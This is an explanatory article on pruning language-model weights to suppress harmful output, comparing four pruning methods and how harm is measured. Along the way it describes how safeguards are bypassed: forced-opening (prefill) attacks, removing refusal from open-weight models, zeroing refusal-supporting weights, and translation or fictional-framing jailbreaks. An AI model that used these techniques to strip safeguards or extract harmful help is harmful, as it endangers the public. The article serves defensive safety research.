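# Pruning connections to stop language models producing harmful content: how it works, what it achieves and where it fails

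## What does it mean to cut a connection in a language model?

Pruning a language model means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. A weight is an adjustable number that determines how strongly one internal value influences another, which is why engineers also call it a connection. A large model has billions of them. Engineers have pruned neural networks since the late 1980s to make them smaller and faster. More recently, some researchers have looked for the weights a model needs to do something unwanted, such as writing usable instructions for a crime, and set only those to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, zeroing roughly five to ten weights in every million.

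### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps, and each step depends on all the text so far, including the part of the answer already written.

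Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. At any point, the list is just the sum of the original numbers and everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last block, one more set of weights converts the total into a score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

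Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each adds to the current token's signal a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward layer consists of neurons and processes each token position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's incoming weights as a pattern detector. If the signal contains the pattern, the neuron takes a large value, and its outgoing weights determine what that value adds to the signal.

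Because the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and keep the rest. The model still runs, and later components compute from the altered total.

### Cutting a weight, a neuron or a pathway

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2, 1 and 3, with incoming weights of 1, −1 and 2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 7. It then applies a simple rule, here "replace anything negative with zero", which leaves 7 unchanged. The outgoing weight is 1, so the neuron adds 7 to one place in the running signal. Other components have already contributed 10 there, so the total is 17, and two later components, A and B, take that total as input.

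| Cut | Neuron's output | Input to A | Input to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| Third incoming weight | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Whole neuron | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pathway from the neuron to A | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Zeroing the third weight makes the neuron insensitive to its third input but does not change its response to the other two. If the inputs were 6, 1 and 3, the trimmed neuron would still give 5. Cutting a connection can release a behaviour as well as suppress one, because some connections lower a neuron's value. Zeroing the second weight, which is negative, raises the original output from 7 to 8.

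Removing the whole neuron makes its output zero whatever the inputs are. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) do this in *Dissecting Language Models* by setting all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Removing a real neuron cuts far more connections than the toy example suggests, because it has one incoming weight for every number in the running signal. Elhage and colleagues put the length of that signal at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

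If we cut a pathway instead, the neuron still produces 7 and B still receives it, and only A computes as though the neuron had contributed nothing. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, cut pathways in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They represented the model as a graph with 11,611 pathways between 158 components (the input, the output, the attention heads and the feed-forward layers). No single weight corresponds to a pathway between two heads, since the heads connect only through the shared signal. Li and colleagues therefore left the stored weights unchanged and altered the receiving component's input while the model ran. They also tried replacing the sending component's value with its average instead of zero. If the neuron in the example averaged 4, A would then receive 14, which is closer to its usual input than 10 is.

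Orgad and colleagues compare their method with lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain region from what a patient loses when it is damaged. If a model stops producing harmful answers when certain weights are set to zero, it needed those weights to produce them. This does not show that the weights are enough by themselves, and they are not. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. "Harmful weights" is therefore shorthand for one part of the mechanism, which also includes the general language machinery that every other task relies on.

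### From smaller networks to missing abilities

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there. Le Cun and colleagues pruned a network that read handwritten digits and had about 2,600 free parameters. After retraining, it performed almost as well with 60% of them gone. They wanted networks that were faster and generalised better from limited training data. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) added lower storage and hardware requirements to these aims. In the 1989 experiments, deleting parameters at random did so much damage that the results could not be plotted on the same scale, and most of the difficulty in pruning since then has been in choosing what to cut.

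Pruning is one of several ways to compress a model. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. People who run models on modest hardware routinely quantise them, so any safety measure built into the weights has to keep working after the rounding.

Pruning for compression aims to shrink a model without noticeably changing its behaviour, whereas pruning to remove a behaviour aims to ruin one chosen ability and leave everything else intact. Li and colleagues targeted toxic text, and found that cutting 12 of the 11,611 pathways in GPT-2 Small made its output less toxic but did not eliminate the toxicity. Pochinkov and Schoots targeted coding, a powerful skill that is safe to experiment on, as a stand-in for more dangerous ones. They could separate coding from general text more easily than they could separate Python from coding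 as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if similar abilities share neurons, and it suggests that removing harmful chemistry while keeping the rest of chemistry may be difficult.

Orgad and colleagues apply the idea to harmful answers in general. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), scores each weight on examples of harmful answers and on examples of ordinary tasks. It then sets to zero the weights that matter for harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks.

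### Refusal, and why jailbreaks get round it

Demand for such a method comes from how developers currently make models safe. They first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model can then draw on whatever that text contains about malware or poisons. Next, they fine-tune it by training the same weights further on a smaller, selected set of data, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. This trained habit of declining is called refusal, and it remains a standard measure of safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December 2026 that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

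A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) gives two general reasons why jailbreaks work. First, safety competes with other training goals, above all following instructions, so an attacker can frame a request so that refusing it means disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. Second, pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may well be able to answer requests in forms that safety training never included.

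Neither reason involves any loss of ability, and a result from November 2026 illustrates this. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked Kimi K3.1 Pro directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Researchers call this test a forced opening, or prefilling. It works because each new token depends on the text before it, so after an opening that already complies, the model is more likely to continue complying than to refuse.

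Safeguards have improved, though unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. By July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

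FAR.AI credits the strong results to layered defences, which include refusal training and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The filters are separate from the model, so they work only while the developer controls the computer it runs on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as a file that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute points out that whoever runs such a model can disable the monitoring and cheaply remove the refusal, and that the developer cannot patch the copies. However, CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, wrote in a July 2026 commentary that it is uncertain whether refusal can be removed from the largest models, and that removing it can degrade them.

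A safeguard that relies on a model's habit of refusing fails if an attacker can remove that habit. If the model lacked the ability to give a usable harmful answer in the first place, an attacker who removed its refusal would gain much less. This is the main attraction of pruning as a safety measure, especially for open-weight models, because few other safeguards still work once someone has downloaded the model.

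### Four things a cut might affect

Researchers need to distinguish between several abilities when deciding what they might want to remove. For example, a model may be asked for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving away a password. The model may have information about what phishing is and how banks write to their customers. It may be able to write a convincing phishing email. It may also be able to recognise the harm, by classifying the request as attempted fraud or explaining what is wrong with it, and it may refuse the request.

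Recognising harm and refusing a request do not always go together. A jailbroken model produces the email even though it might correctly label the same request as fraud if asked. An over-cautious model refuses a harmless question about how to spot phishing. Some evidence from inside models also suggests that recognition and refusal are separate. *HARC* (2026) compares the patterns in the running signal that go with each, in two small open-weight models, and reports that they diverge at certain depths, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal pattern while the harm pattern remains, which would explain why a model can comply with a request that it evidently registers as harmful.

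Orgad and colleagues divide the abilities slightly differently. They test how well a model generates harmful content, refuses to produce it, explains its harm and detects it. Explaining and detecting harm are both forms of recognising it. They test for the underlying knowledge indirectly, by checking whether fine-tuning brings the harmful answers back. They connect the gap between understanding harmful content and producing it to a philosophical distinction, usually credited to Gilbert Ryle, between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

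The value of a cut depends on which of the four it affects. If it only strengthens refusal, the model will look safer in ordinary tests but may fail against a good jailbreak. If it damages recognition, the model becomes useless for content moderation, which requires it to identify harmful material. A cut that stops production but spares the facts could leave the model suitable for moderation, but further training might use what remains in the weights to rebuild the lost ability.

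Unlearning is any change to a trained model meant to make it behave as if it had never learned certain material. The aim is usually to remove the facts themselves. Developers might want this for private data, for instance, after someone withdraws consent. Pochinkov and Schoots call their pruning unlearning, although it removes a skill rather than facts. Orgad and colleagues distinguish B-TAP from unlearning because it targets the production of harmful answers and doesn't try to erase what the model knows.

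## How are the connections to cut chosen?

The most direct way to learn whether a weight matters for harmful answers is to set it to zero, measure what changes, and restore it. According to *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), doing this for every connection takes one pass over the data per connection, plus one for the intact network. This is impractical even for a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Researchers instead either work with fewer, larger pieces of the model or estimate the effect of each cut at the same time, without making any of them.

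Whichever method they use, researchers need two sets of text, one with examples of the behaviour to remove and one with examples of the behaviour to keep. A connection that helps a model write phishing emails may well help it write every other kind of email too, and researchers could only detect this with the second set.

### Learning which pathways to close

GPT-2 Small has only 11,611 connections between components, few enough that Li and colleagues could give each one an adjustable setting, w, between 0 and 1. When w is 1, the receiving component gets the sender's actual value, v. When w is 0, it gets a fixed replacement, μ, which is either zero or the sender's average. In between, it gets the mixture w × v + (1 − w) × μ. Researchers call the full set of settings a mask.

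All the dials start at 1, so at first the model behaves normally. Li and colleagues then trained the dials, leaving the model's own weights alone, to make this total as small as possible:

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × penalty for cuts

Loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to a piece of text, so a model that predicts the text well has a low loss. The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, the second makes it worse at predicting toxic text, and α (0.2 in the main run) sets the weight of the second. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages. The toxic text was posts from a 4chan message board, all scored above 0.9 out of 1 by Google's toxicity classifier. The penalty on cuts grew during training, so that the search would first find effective cuts and then undo the unnecessary ones. (The formula printed for GPT-2 adds up the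 dial settings, which would encourage cuts. This looks like a mistake, since the penalty is described as discouraging them.) At the end, Li and colleagues rounded every dial to 0 or 1.

The main run closed 12 pathways. The average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts fell from roughly 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had produced the worst continuations, it fell from 0.94 to 0.57. Loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.26 to 4.28. A second run, which used averages instead of zeros as replacement values, closed 84 pathways and reduced the two toxicity figures to 0.28 and 0.44.

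Fine-tuning on the first two terms almost eliminated toxicity, reducing it to about 0.01, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Its loss on that text rose from 4.6 to 7.4, while the 12 cuts left it at 4.6. Li and colleagues argue that a mask has an advantage here because it can only remove connections the model already has, whereas fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights and can memorise the toxic examples.

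Li and colleagues designed the training to raise the loss on toxic text, but the 12 cuts raised it only from 4.95 to 5.03, and the 84 cuts slightly lowered it. The altered model therefore predicted other people's toxic posts about as well as before, yet it wrote less toxic text itself. Loss on text that a model didn't write may therefore be a poor guide to what it will write. This matters for B-TAP, which also relies on loss, although it measures the loss on answers that a copy of the same model wrote.

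Li and colleagues also tried their method on individual weights, in a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. Cutting 400 of its 38,000 weights reduced its accuracy on one chosen digit to 21%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 99% to 97%. Doing the same in a large language model would mean training an extra parameter for each of several billion weights to determine whether to cut it.

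### Ranking neurons by how active they are

Pochinkov and Schoots avoid training. They observed that most neurons output values close to zero most of the time, and assumed that a neuron contributes information when its value is far from zero. They tried four measures of this: how often the value is positive, its average size, its root mean square (which gives extra weight to large values) and its standard deviation. Average size was the most reliable, and they used it for most of their results.

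Each neuron's score is its importance on the text they want the model to fail at, divided by its importance on the text they want to keep:

score = importance on target text ÷ (importance on general text + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron's activation has an average size of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on general text, giving it a score of about 6. Another averages 3 on both, so its score is 1. The second neuron is five times as active on code as the first, but it stays because it is just as active on general text.

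Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, run the text through the pruned model, compute new scores and repeat, for up to 50 rounds. In the largest version of Meta's OPT that they tested, with 6.7 billion weights, they could reduce accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%.

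Pochinkov and Schoots also compared pruning feed-forward neurons with pruning attention neurons, the individual values that an attention head computes before adding its output to the running signal. In the 1.3-billion-weight OPT, pruning feed-forward neurons opened a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the damage to code and the damage to general text, compared with 28 points for attention neurons. In Pythia, a similar model from EleutherAI, both methods produced a gap of about 46 points. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference between the models comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, which OPT's developers used and Pythia's did not. If they are right, how easily pruning can remove an ability depends partly on how the model was trained.

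The method was also tested on toxic text. Removing 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of its generated comments that were toxic from 3.5% to 0.3%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, a single round that removed 0.5% of each type of neuron reduced the toxic share from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. These are good results, but the models produced very little toxic text to begin with, and nobody was trying to make them produce it.

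A more basic problem is that a neuron can be active during a behaviour without causing it. It might respond to offensive text without helping to produce the next offensive word. *CausalDetox* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters in practice. It compares two ways of ranking the attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B. One uses a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless text by a head's output. The other uses a score designed to estimate whether the head causes toxic output. Switching off the top heads in the causal ranking reduced toxicity steadily, by 6.9% with 6 heads and 16.4% with 36. With the probe's ranking, toxicity was 3.1% higher after 12 heads were switched off, and perplexity had nearly doubled after 36. Probes differ from measures of activity, but both detect association, so activity measures probably have the same weakness.

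### B-TAP: estimating every cut from a gradient

Orgad and colleagues estimate how cutting each weight would affect a harmful answer. They take 512 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and use 412 to choose weights and the other 100 to tune the settings. Because a model that refuses won't produce the harmful answers they need, they generate them with a copy of the same model that has its refusal disabled. Models that have only been pretrained do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers force their answers to begin with ten tokens from the instruction-following version of the same model, also with its refusal disabled.

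For each request and answer, researchers compute the loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. They then compute the gradient, g, for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases slightly. Developers normally use gradients to adjust weights during training, but this step leaves the weights unchanged.

The gradient leads to an estimate through the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line near the current point. If a weight W changes by a small amount d, then

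L(W + d) ≈ L(W) + g × d

Setting the weight to zero means changing it by d = −W. Substituting this gives

L(0) − L(W) ≈ −W × g

Orgad and colleagues define a weight's importance score as I = W × g, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I. If the score is negative, zeroing the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely. The weight therefore supports the harmful answer and is a candidate for cutting. They leave weights with positive scores alone because those weights work against the harmful answer.

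The score comes from Lee and colleagues, who derived it slightly differently. They multiplied each weight by a switch that is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent, then calculated how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move from 1 toward 0. The result is again W × g. Software can compute it for every weight in one forward and one backward pass through the network, instead of running billions of separate tests.

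Lee and colleagues wanted to prune image classifiers before training them. They ignored the sign of a connection's effect because they only cared whether the effect was large. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives their score as the absolute value of weight times gradient. The sign is essential for removing a behaviour, because without it a weight that suppresses harmful answers would rank as highly as one that supports them. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that cutting the suppressors makes a model more harmful, and used this to build test models whose refusal no longer works.

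They average each weight's score over the harmful examples and take the fraction q of weights that most strongly support the answers. Next, they compute scores on 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a dataset called Alpaca, in a version without safety-related prompts. This time they do ignore the sign, because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks, and they consider the sign noisier and harder to interpret there. The fraction p with the largest scores forms a protected list. The weights they cut are those on the first list that are not on the second:

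S(p, q) = S_harmful(q) − S_ordinary(p)

The minus sign here means removing the members of one set from another. An example with three invented weights shows how the rules combine. In this example, a weight is protected if its score on ordinary answers is above 0.1 in absolute value.

| Weight | Value (W) | Gradient on harmful answers (g) | Harm score (I = W × g) | Size of score on ordinary answers | Outcome |
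|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.005 | Cut |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.12 | 0.01 | Kept: works against the harmful answer |
| Third | −0.8 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.40 | Kept: ordinary tasks need it |

Zeroing the first weight raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1. Since the loss is a logarithm, this makes the answer about 10% less likely. Zeroing the second weight would lower the loss by about 0.12, making the answer about 13% more likely. The third weight supports the harmful answer twice as strongly as the first. It would have been cut before the others if the model didn't rely on it even more for ordinary answers.

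A single real weight rarely has an effect this large. Orgad and colleagues cut between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight model. As a check, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size in the same parts of the model. This had essentially no effect on harmful answers or ordinary performance, so the result depends on which weights they cut, not just how many.

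Orgad and colleagues choose p and q by trying many combinations and measuring the StrongREJECT score and the accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for each. The StrongREJECT score is an automatic rating from 0 to 1 of how far an answer complies with a harmful request and gives specific help. Among the combinations that keep this score below 0.1, they take the one with the best trivia accuracy. If none gets that low, they take the one with the lowest score among those that lose no more than a tenth of the trivia accuracy. They say better settings may exist, because they wanted to show that the two abilities can be separated, not to remove as much harm as possible.

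Some of the other choices also rest on experiments. Chat models normally receive text with special markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Leaving out this markup when computing scores worked much better, perhaps because the scores otherwise pick out weights that process it. For the protected list, 412 examples worked better than 128, and larger samples gave no meaningful improvement. The list can protect only the weights those examples use, so it would not stop the researchers from cutting the weights behind a specialised skill that never comes up in Alpaca.

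A negative score also does not show how a weight supports a harmful answer. The weight might help to compose the content, or it might only inhibit refusal. Because the intact model tends to refuse, a weight that inhibits refusal also makes the harmful answer more likely, and so gets a negative score. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruned models refuse more often, and they infer that some of the chosen weights normally inhibit refusal. They have to test the pruned model with its refusal disabled to tell the two effects apart.

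### Pruning without gradients

Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software must store a gradient for each weight as well as the weight itself. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that needs only forward passes, so that it would run on modest hardware. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do well when trained by themselves. Si and colleagues suggest that some subnetworks are responsible for unsafe answers.

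The researchers first collect safe and unsafe answers from the model itself. They give it a range of prompts, limit its answers to 50 tokens, and label them using Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. They check the labels against a list of common refusal phrases. Then they group the safe and unsafe answers separately into 32 clusters by similarity and sample 32 representative examples from each set. Limits of 25 or 100 tokens gave worse results, as did using 128 or 256 clusters.

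To score the weights, they use Wanda, a compression method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023). Engineers had often pruned networks by removing the smallest weights. Sun and colleagues argued that the size of the input matters too. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of 2 contributes only 2, so it would be a mistake to cut the smaller weight first. The problem is acute in large language models, where a few inputs can be about 100 times the typical size. Wanda's score is

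S = |W| × ‖X‖

where |W| is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign, and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the one input that the weight receives. To get ‖X‖, you square the input's value at every token, add up the squares and take the square root.

Si and colleagues make two changes. They count only the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt, because the unsafe behaviour occurs while the model is answering. They also compute the score separately for unsafe and safe answers and divide one by the other:

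ratio = S_unsafe ÷ (S_safe + ε)

As printed, their formula for the score adds up the size of each token's entire input to a component, whereas Sun and colleagues measure each input separately. This would multiply every weight in a component by the same number. The ratio would then be practically identical for all of those weights, so it couldn't be used to rank them. The software presumably uses Sun and colleagues' original measure.

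Even with the original measure, the size of the weight almost cancels out of the ratio because it appears in both S_unsafe and S_safe. Suppose an input has an overall size of 6 during unsafe answers and 2 during safe ones. A weight of 0.5 on that input scores 3 and 1, for a ratio of 3. A weight of 0.01 scores 0.06 and 0.02, and the ratio is still 3. Unless the scores are so small that ε matters, the ratio depends only on how active the input is during unsafe answers compared with safe ones.

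This makes the method very close to that of Pochinkov and Schoots. In the second half of a feed-forward layer, the inputs are the outputs of neurons, so all of a neuron's outgoing weights share the same ratio and tend to be cut together. In the part of an attention layer that writes to the running signal, the inputs are the attention neurons. Si and colleagues' procedure made cuts only in these two places. In Mistral-7B, it pruned 27 components, 18 of them attention outputs and 9 second feed-forward layers. So although the method scores individual weights, it comes close to disconnecting whole neurons that are unusually active during unsafe answers. It also shares the weakness of using activity as evidence, because the ratio doesn't measure whether an input makes an unsafe answer more likely.

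To decide which components to prune, Si and colleagues first put the ratios on a common scale by subtracting each component's average ratio and dividing by its standard deviation. They then score each component by adding up the top 10% of its results. This favours components in which a few inputs stand out from the rest. A component whose inputs were all twice as active during unsafe answers would not score higher for it, because subtracting the average removes any difference that all the inputs share.

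Si and colleagues then prune in rounds. In the greedy version, they prune 10% of the weights in the highest-scoring component, recompute the scores and repeat until they have removed at least 3% of the model's weights. In the beam search version, they keep five partly pruned models at a time, try up to five further cuts on each, and carry the best five results into the next round. They aim to keep models with a low loss on safe examples and a high loss on unsafe ones, but the printed formula would select for the opposite, because it subtracts the unsafe loss from the safe loss and keeps the highest results. Finally, they choose one of the saved models based on its safety and usefulness.

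Both searches prune in rounds because cutting connections all at once can make the model much less useful. Pruning 3% of Mistral-7B's connections uniformly in one go lowered its usefulness rating from 8.1 to 2.7 out of 10. With either search, the rating stayed around 7 and unsafe answers fell from 23% to below 2%.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it cuts | How it ranks candidates | Text used | Computation | Share removed |
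|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pathways between components | Trains a dial for each pathway | 10,000 web samples, plus toxic posts | Training the dials | 12 or 84 of 11,611 pathways |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | Neurons | Activity on target text ÷ activity on general text | Samples of the target text and of general text | Repeated forward passes on one consumer graphics card | 2% of feed-forward neurons per round for coding; 6.5% of attention neurons for toxicity in GPT-2 Large |
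| Orgad and colleagues (B-TAP) | Individual weights | Weight × gradient, with a protected list | 412 harmful and 412 ordinary answers | A forward and a backward pass over each set, then a search for p and q | 0.0005–0.001% of weights |
| Si and colleagues | Weights, largely grouped by input | Wanda score on unsafe answers ÷ score on safe answers | 32 unsafe and 32 safe answers | Repeated forward passes: about 8 minutes (greedy) or 41 minutes (beam) for Mistral-7B | Search stops at 3% of weights |

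The methods differ most strikingly in the last column, where Si and colleagues' limit is 3,000 to 6,000 times the share that B-TAP removes. B-TAP may cut fewer unnecessary weights, since it can remove one weight from a neuron and leave the others. But the gap isn't enough to conclude that B-TAP has found the true location of harmful behaviour, because the two teams ran their main experiments on different models. Si and colleagues also fixed their 10% steps and 3% limit in advance, while Orgad and colleagues searched for settings that spared trivia accuracy. A fair comparison would apply both methods to one model and measure how much each has to cut for the same reduction in harm.

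The source of the harmful examples may matter as much as the formula. Si and colleagues use unsafe answers that the model gives without any attack, so requests it reliably refuses add nothing to the unsafe set. Orgad and colleagues use a copy of the model that cannot refuse, so they also get answers to requests that the original would answer only after a jailbreak. Si and colleagues also depend on their classifier, which catches 69% of unsafe content in Meta's own tests, so some unsafe answers may have ended up among the safe examples and made the ratio less precise.

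The gradient-free method needs fewer computing resources, but this advantage is limited. The greedy search needed 18 gigabytes of memory for Mistral-7B, which a good consumer graphics card can provide. The beam search is more demanding, taking 48 gigabytes and more than four and a half hours on Mistral-Small, which has 23 billion weights. Any organisation that can train such a model could easily run B-TAP's backward pass over a few hundred short examples.

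### What the scores miss

Setting a weight to zero is often a large change, and the Taylor approximation is only reliable for small ones. Suppose the loss is (W − 0.5)² and the weight is currently 0.5. The loss is at its minimum, so the gradient and the score are both zero, but zeroing the weight would raise the loss by 0.25. Older pruning methods dealt with this by measuring curvature. Lee and colleagues give the usual formula as half the squared weight times the second derivative, which is 0.25 in this example. A well-trained model may also have gradients close to zero on ordinary text, in which case B-TAP's protected list could leave out weights that ordinary tasks need.

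Weights also depend on each other, which scoring each weight separately cannot capture. Suppose a neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and their product lowers the loss on a harmful answer by 1. Each weight has a score of −1, so adding the scores predicts that cutting both will raise the loss by 2. The loss actually rises by only 1, because cutting either weight already reduces the product to zero. Cutting the other weight as well doesn't raise the loss further and might damage something else.

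Backup routes cause the opposite error. Suppose two weights, again both equal to 1, feed the same total, and the model can write the harmful answer as long as the total is at least 1. Cutting either weight alone leaves the total at 1, so the model can still write the answer and both weights score zero. Cutting both would block the answer, but a method that cuts the highest-scoring weights would keep them.

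Measuring the interaction between every pair of weights is not feasible, since eight billion weights form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, but compression may not require it. Sun and colleagues compared Wanda with SparseGPT, which, unlike Wanda, accounts for interactions between weights that feed the same output. With half the weights removed from the largest LLaMA model (65 billion weights), accuracy on seven tasks averaged 66.7% with Wanda and 66.3% with SparseGPT, compared with 67.0% for the intact model. This is only weak evidence that interactions can be ignored when pruning for safety, because a compressed model needs just one working route to each ability, while removing an ability requires breaking every route to it.

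One practical remedy is to cut a little, recompute the scores and repeat. When two routes back each other up, removing one makes the other indispensable, so its score rises. Pochinkov and Schoots gave this as a reason for pruning in rounds, although it worked only slightly better than cutting everything at once. The beam search also compares different sequences of cuts, which brought a small gain over the greedy version. Li and colleagues adjust their dials together during training, so as one route starts to close, the gradient for its backup can grow.

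Orgad and colleagues score the weights once, on the intact model, and make all the cuts together. In a control experiment, they kept the weights chosen for pruning and cut the next batch in the ranking instead. Harmful output still fell, though by less than when they cut the chosen weights, and the difference was largest when they combined disabled refusal with a forced opening. This indicates that the highest-ranked weights matter most, but that the model also draws on lower-ranked weights that the original pruning leaves in place.

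## How do researchers measure whether the harmful ability has gone?

Pruned models tend to refuse more often, so a drop in harmful answers doesn't prove that the harmful ability has gone. To test for it, researchers need harmful requests that weren't used to choose which connections to prune, a way to bypass refusals, and a score for how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. They also need to test the model on ordinary tasks, because pruning could reduce harmful answers simply by damaging the model's general ability to write.

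### Getting an answer worth scoring

Orgad and colleagues used AdvBench to choose which weights to prune, but ran their main tests on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests. These came from five of HEx-PHI's 11 categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. Using a separate collection matters because AdvBench is repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. If researchers split such a set at random, near-copies of the same request end up in both the prompts used to choose weights and the prompts used for testing.

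Si and colleagues tested on HarmBench, which includes AdvBench prompts, and compared its prompts with those they had used to choose which connections to prune. The average similarity was 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical wording, and they found no near-exact matches. The test prompts are therefore unlikely to be copies of the earlier ones, but the two sets could still contain the same requests in different words.

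Getting past a model's refusal can take more than one technique. Orgad and colleagues found that the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored only 0.17 out of 1 for harm with a forced opening, but 0.64 when they also disabled its refusal. The model was already able to produce harmful content, but the forced opening alone mostly failed to bring this out. They therefore test each model with the two techniques separately and together.

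Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety fine-tuning. Dolphin rarely refuses, so a lower score means a worse answer. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. A pruned model's low score is therefore weak evidence that the harmful ability has gone, unless the intact model scores well under the same attack. Orgad and colleagues dropped some comparisons for this reason. Under one attack, for example, the intact Qwen models complied but wrote about Marvel characters and fitness tips.

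Checking only one answer per request may also miss harmful behaviour. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B on 50 AdvBench requests without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as harmful. When it answered each one 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, according to a model that applied StrongREJECT's instructions. The figure was about 42% in an informal manual check.

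If each answer has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60%. An average score describes a typical answer, so it can look reassuring even if an attacker who keeps trying would eventually succeed.

### Refusal phrases and safety classifiers

The scoring method that takes the least computation is to search an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if none appears. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword method with a fine-tuned classifier and Qwen3-30B prompted with StrongREJECT's instructions. The first three rows below average the results for three small models, and the last is for Llama 2-7B alone. Each figure is the share of requests for which the attack counted as successful.

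| Attack | Keywords | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, asked 100 times | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal but are no use to an attacker.

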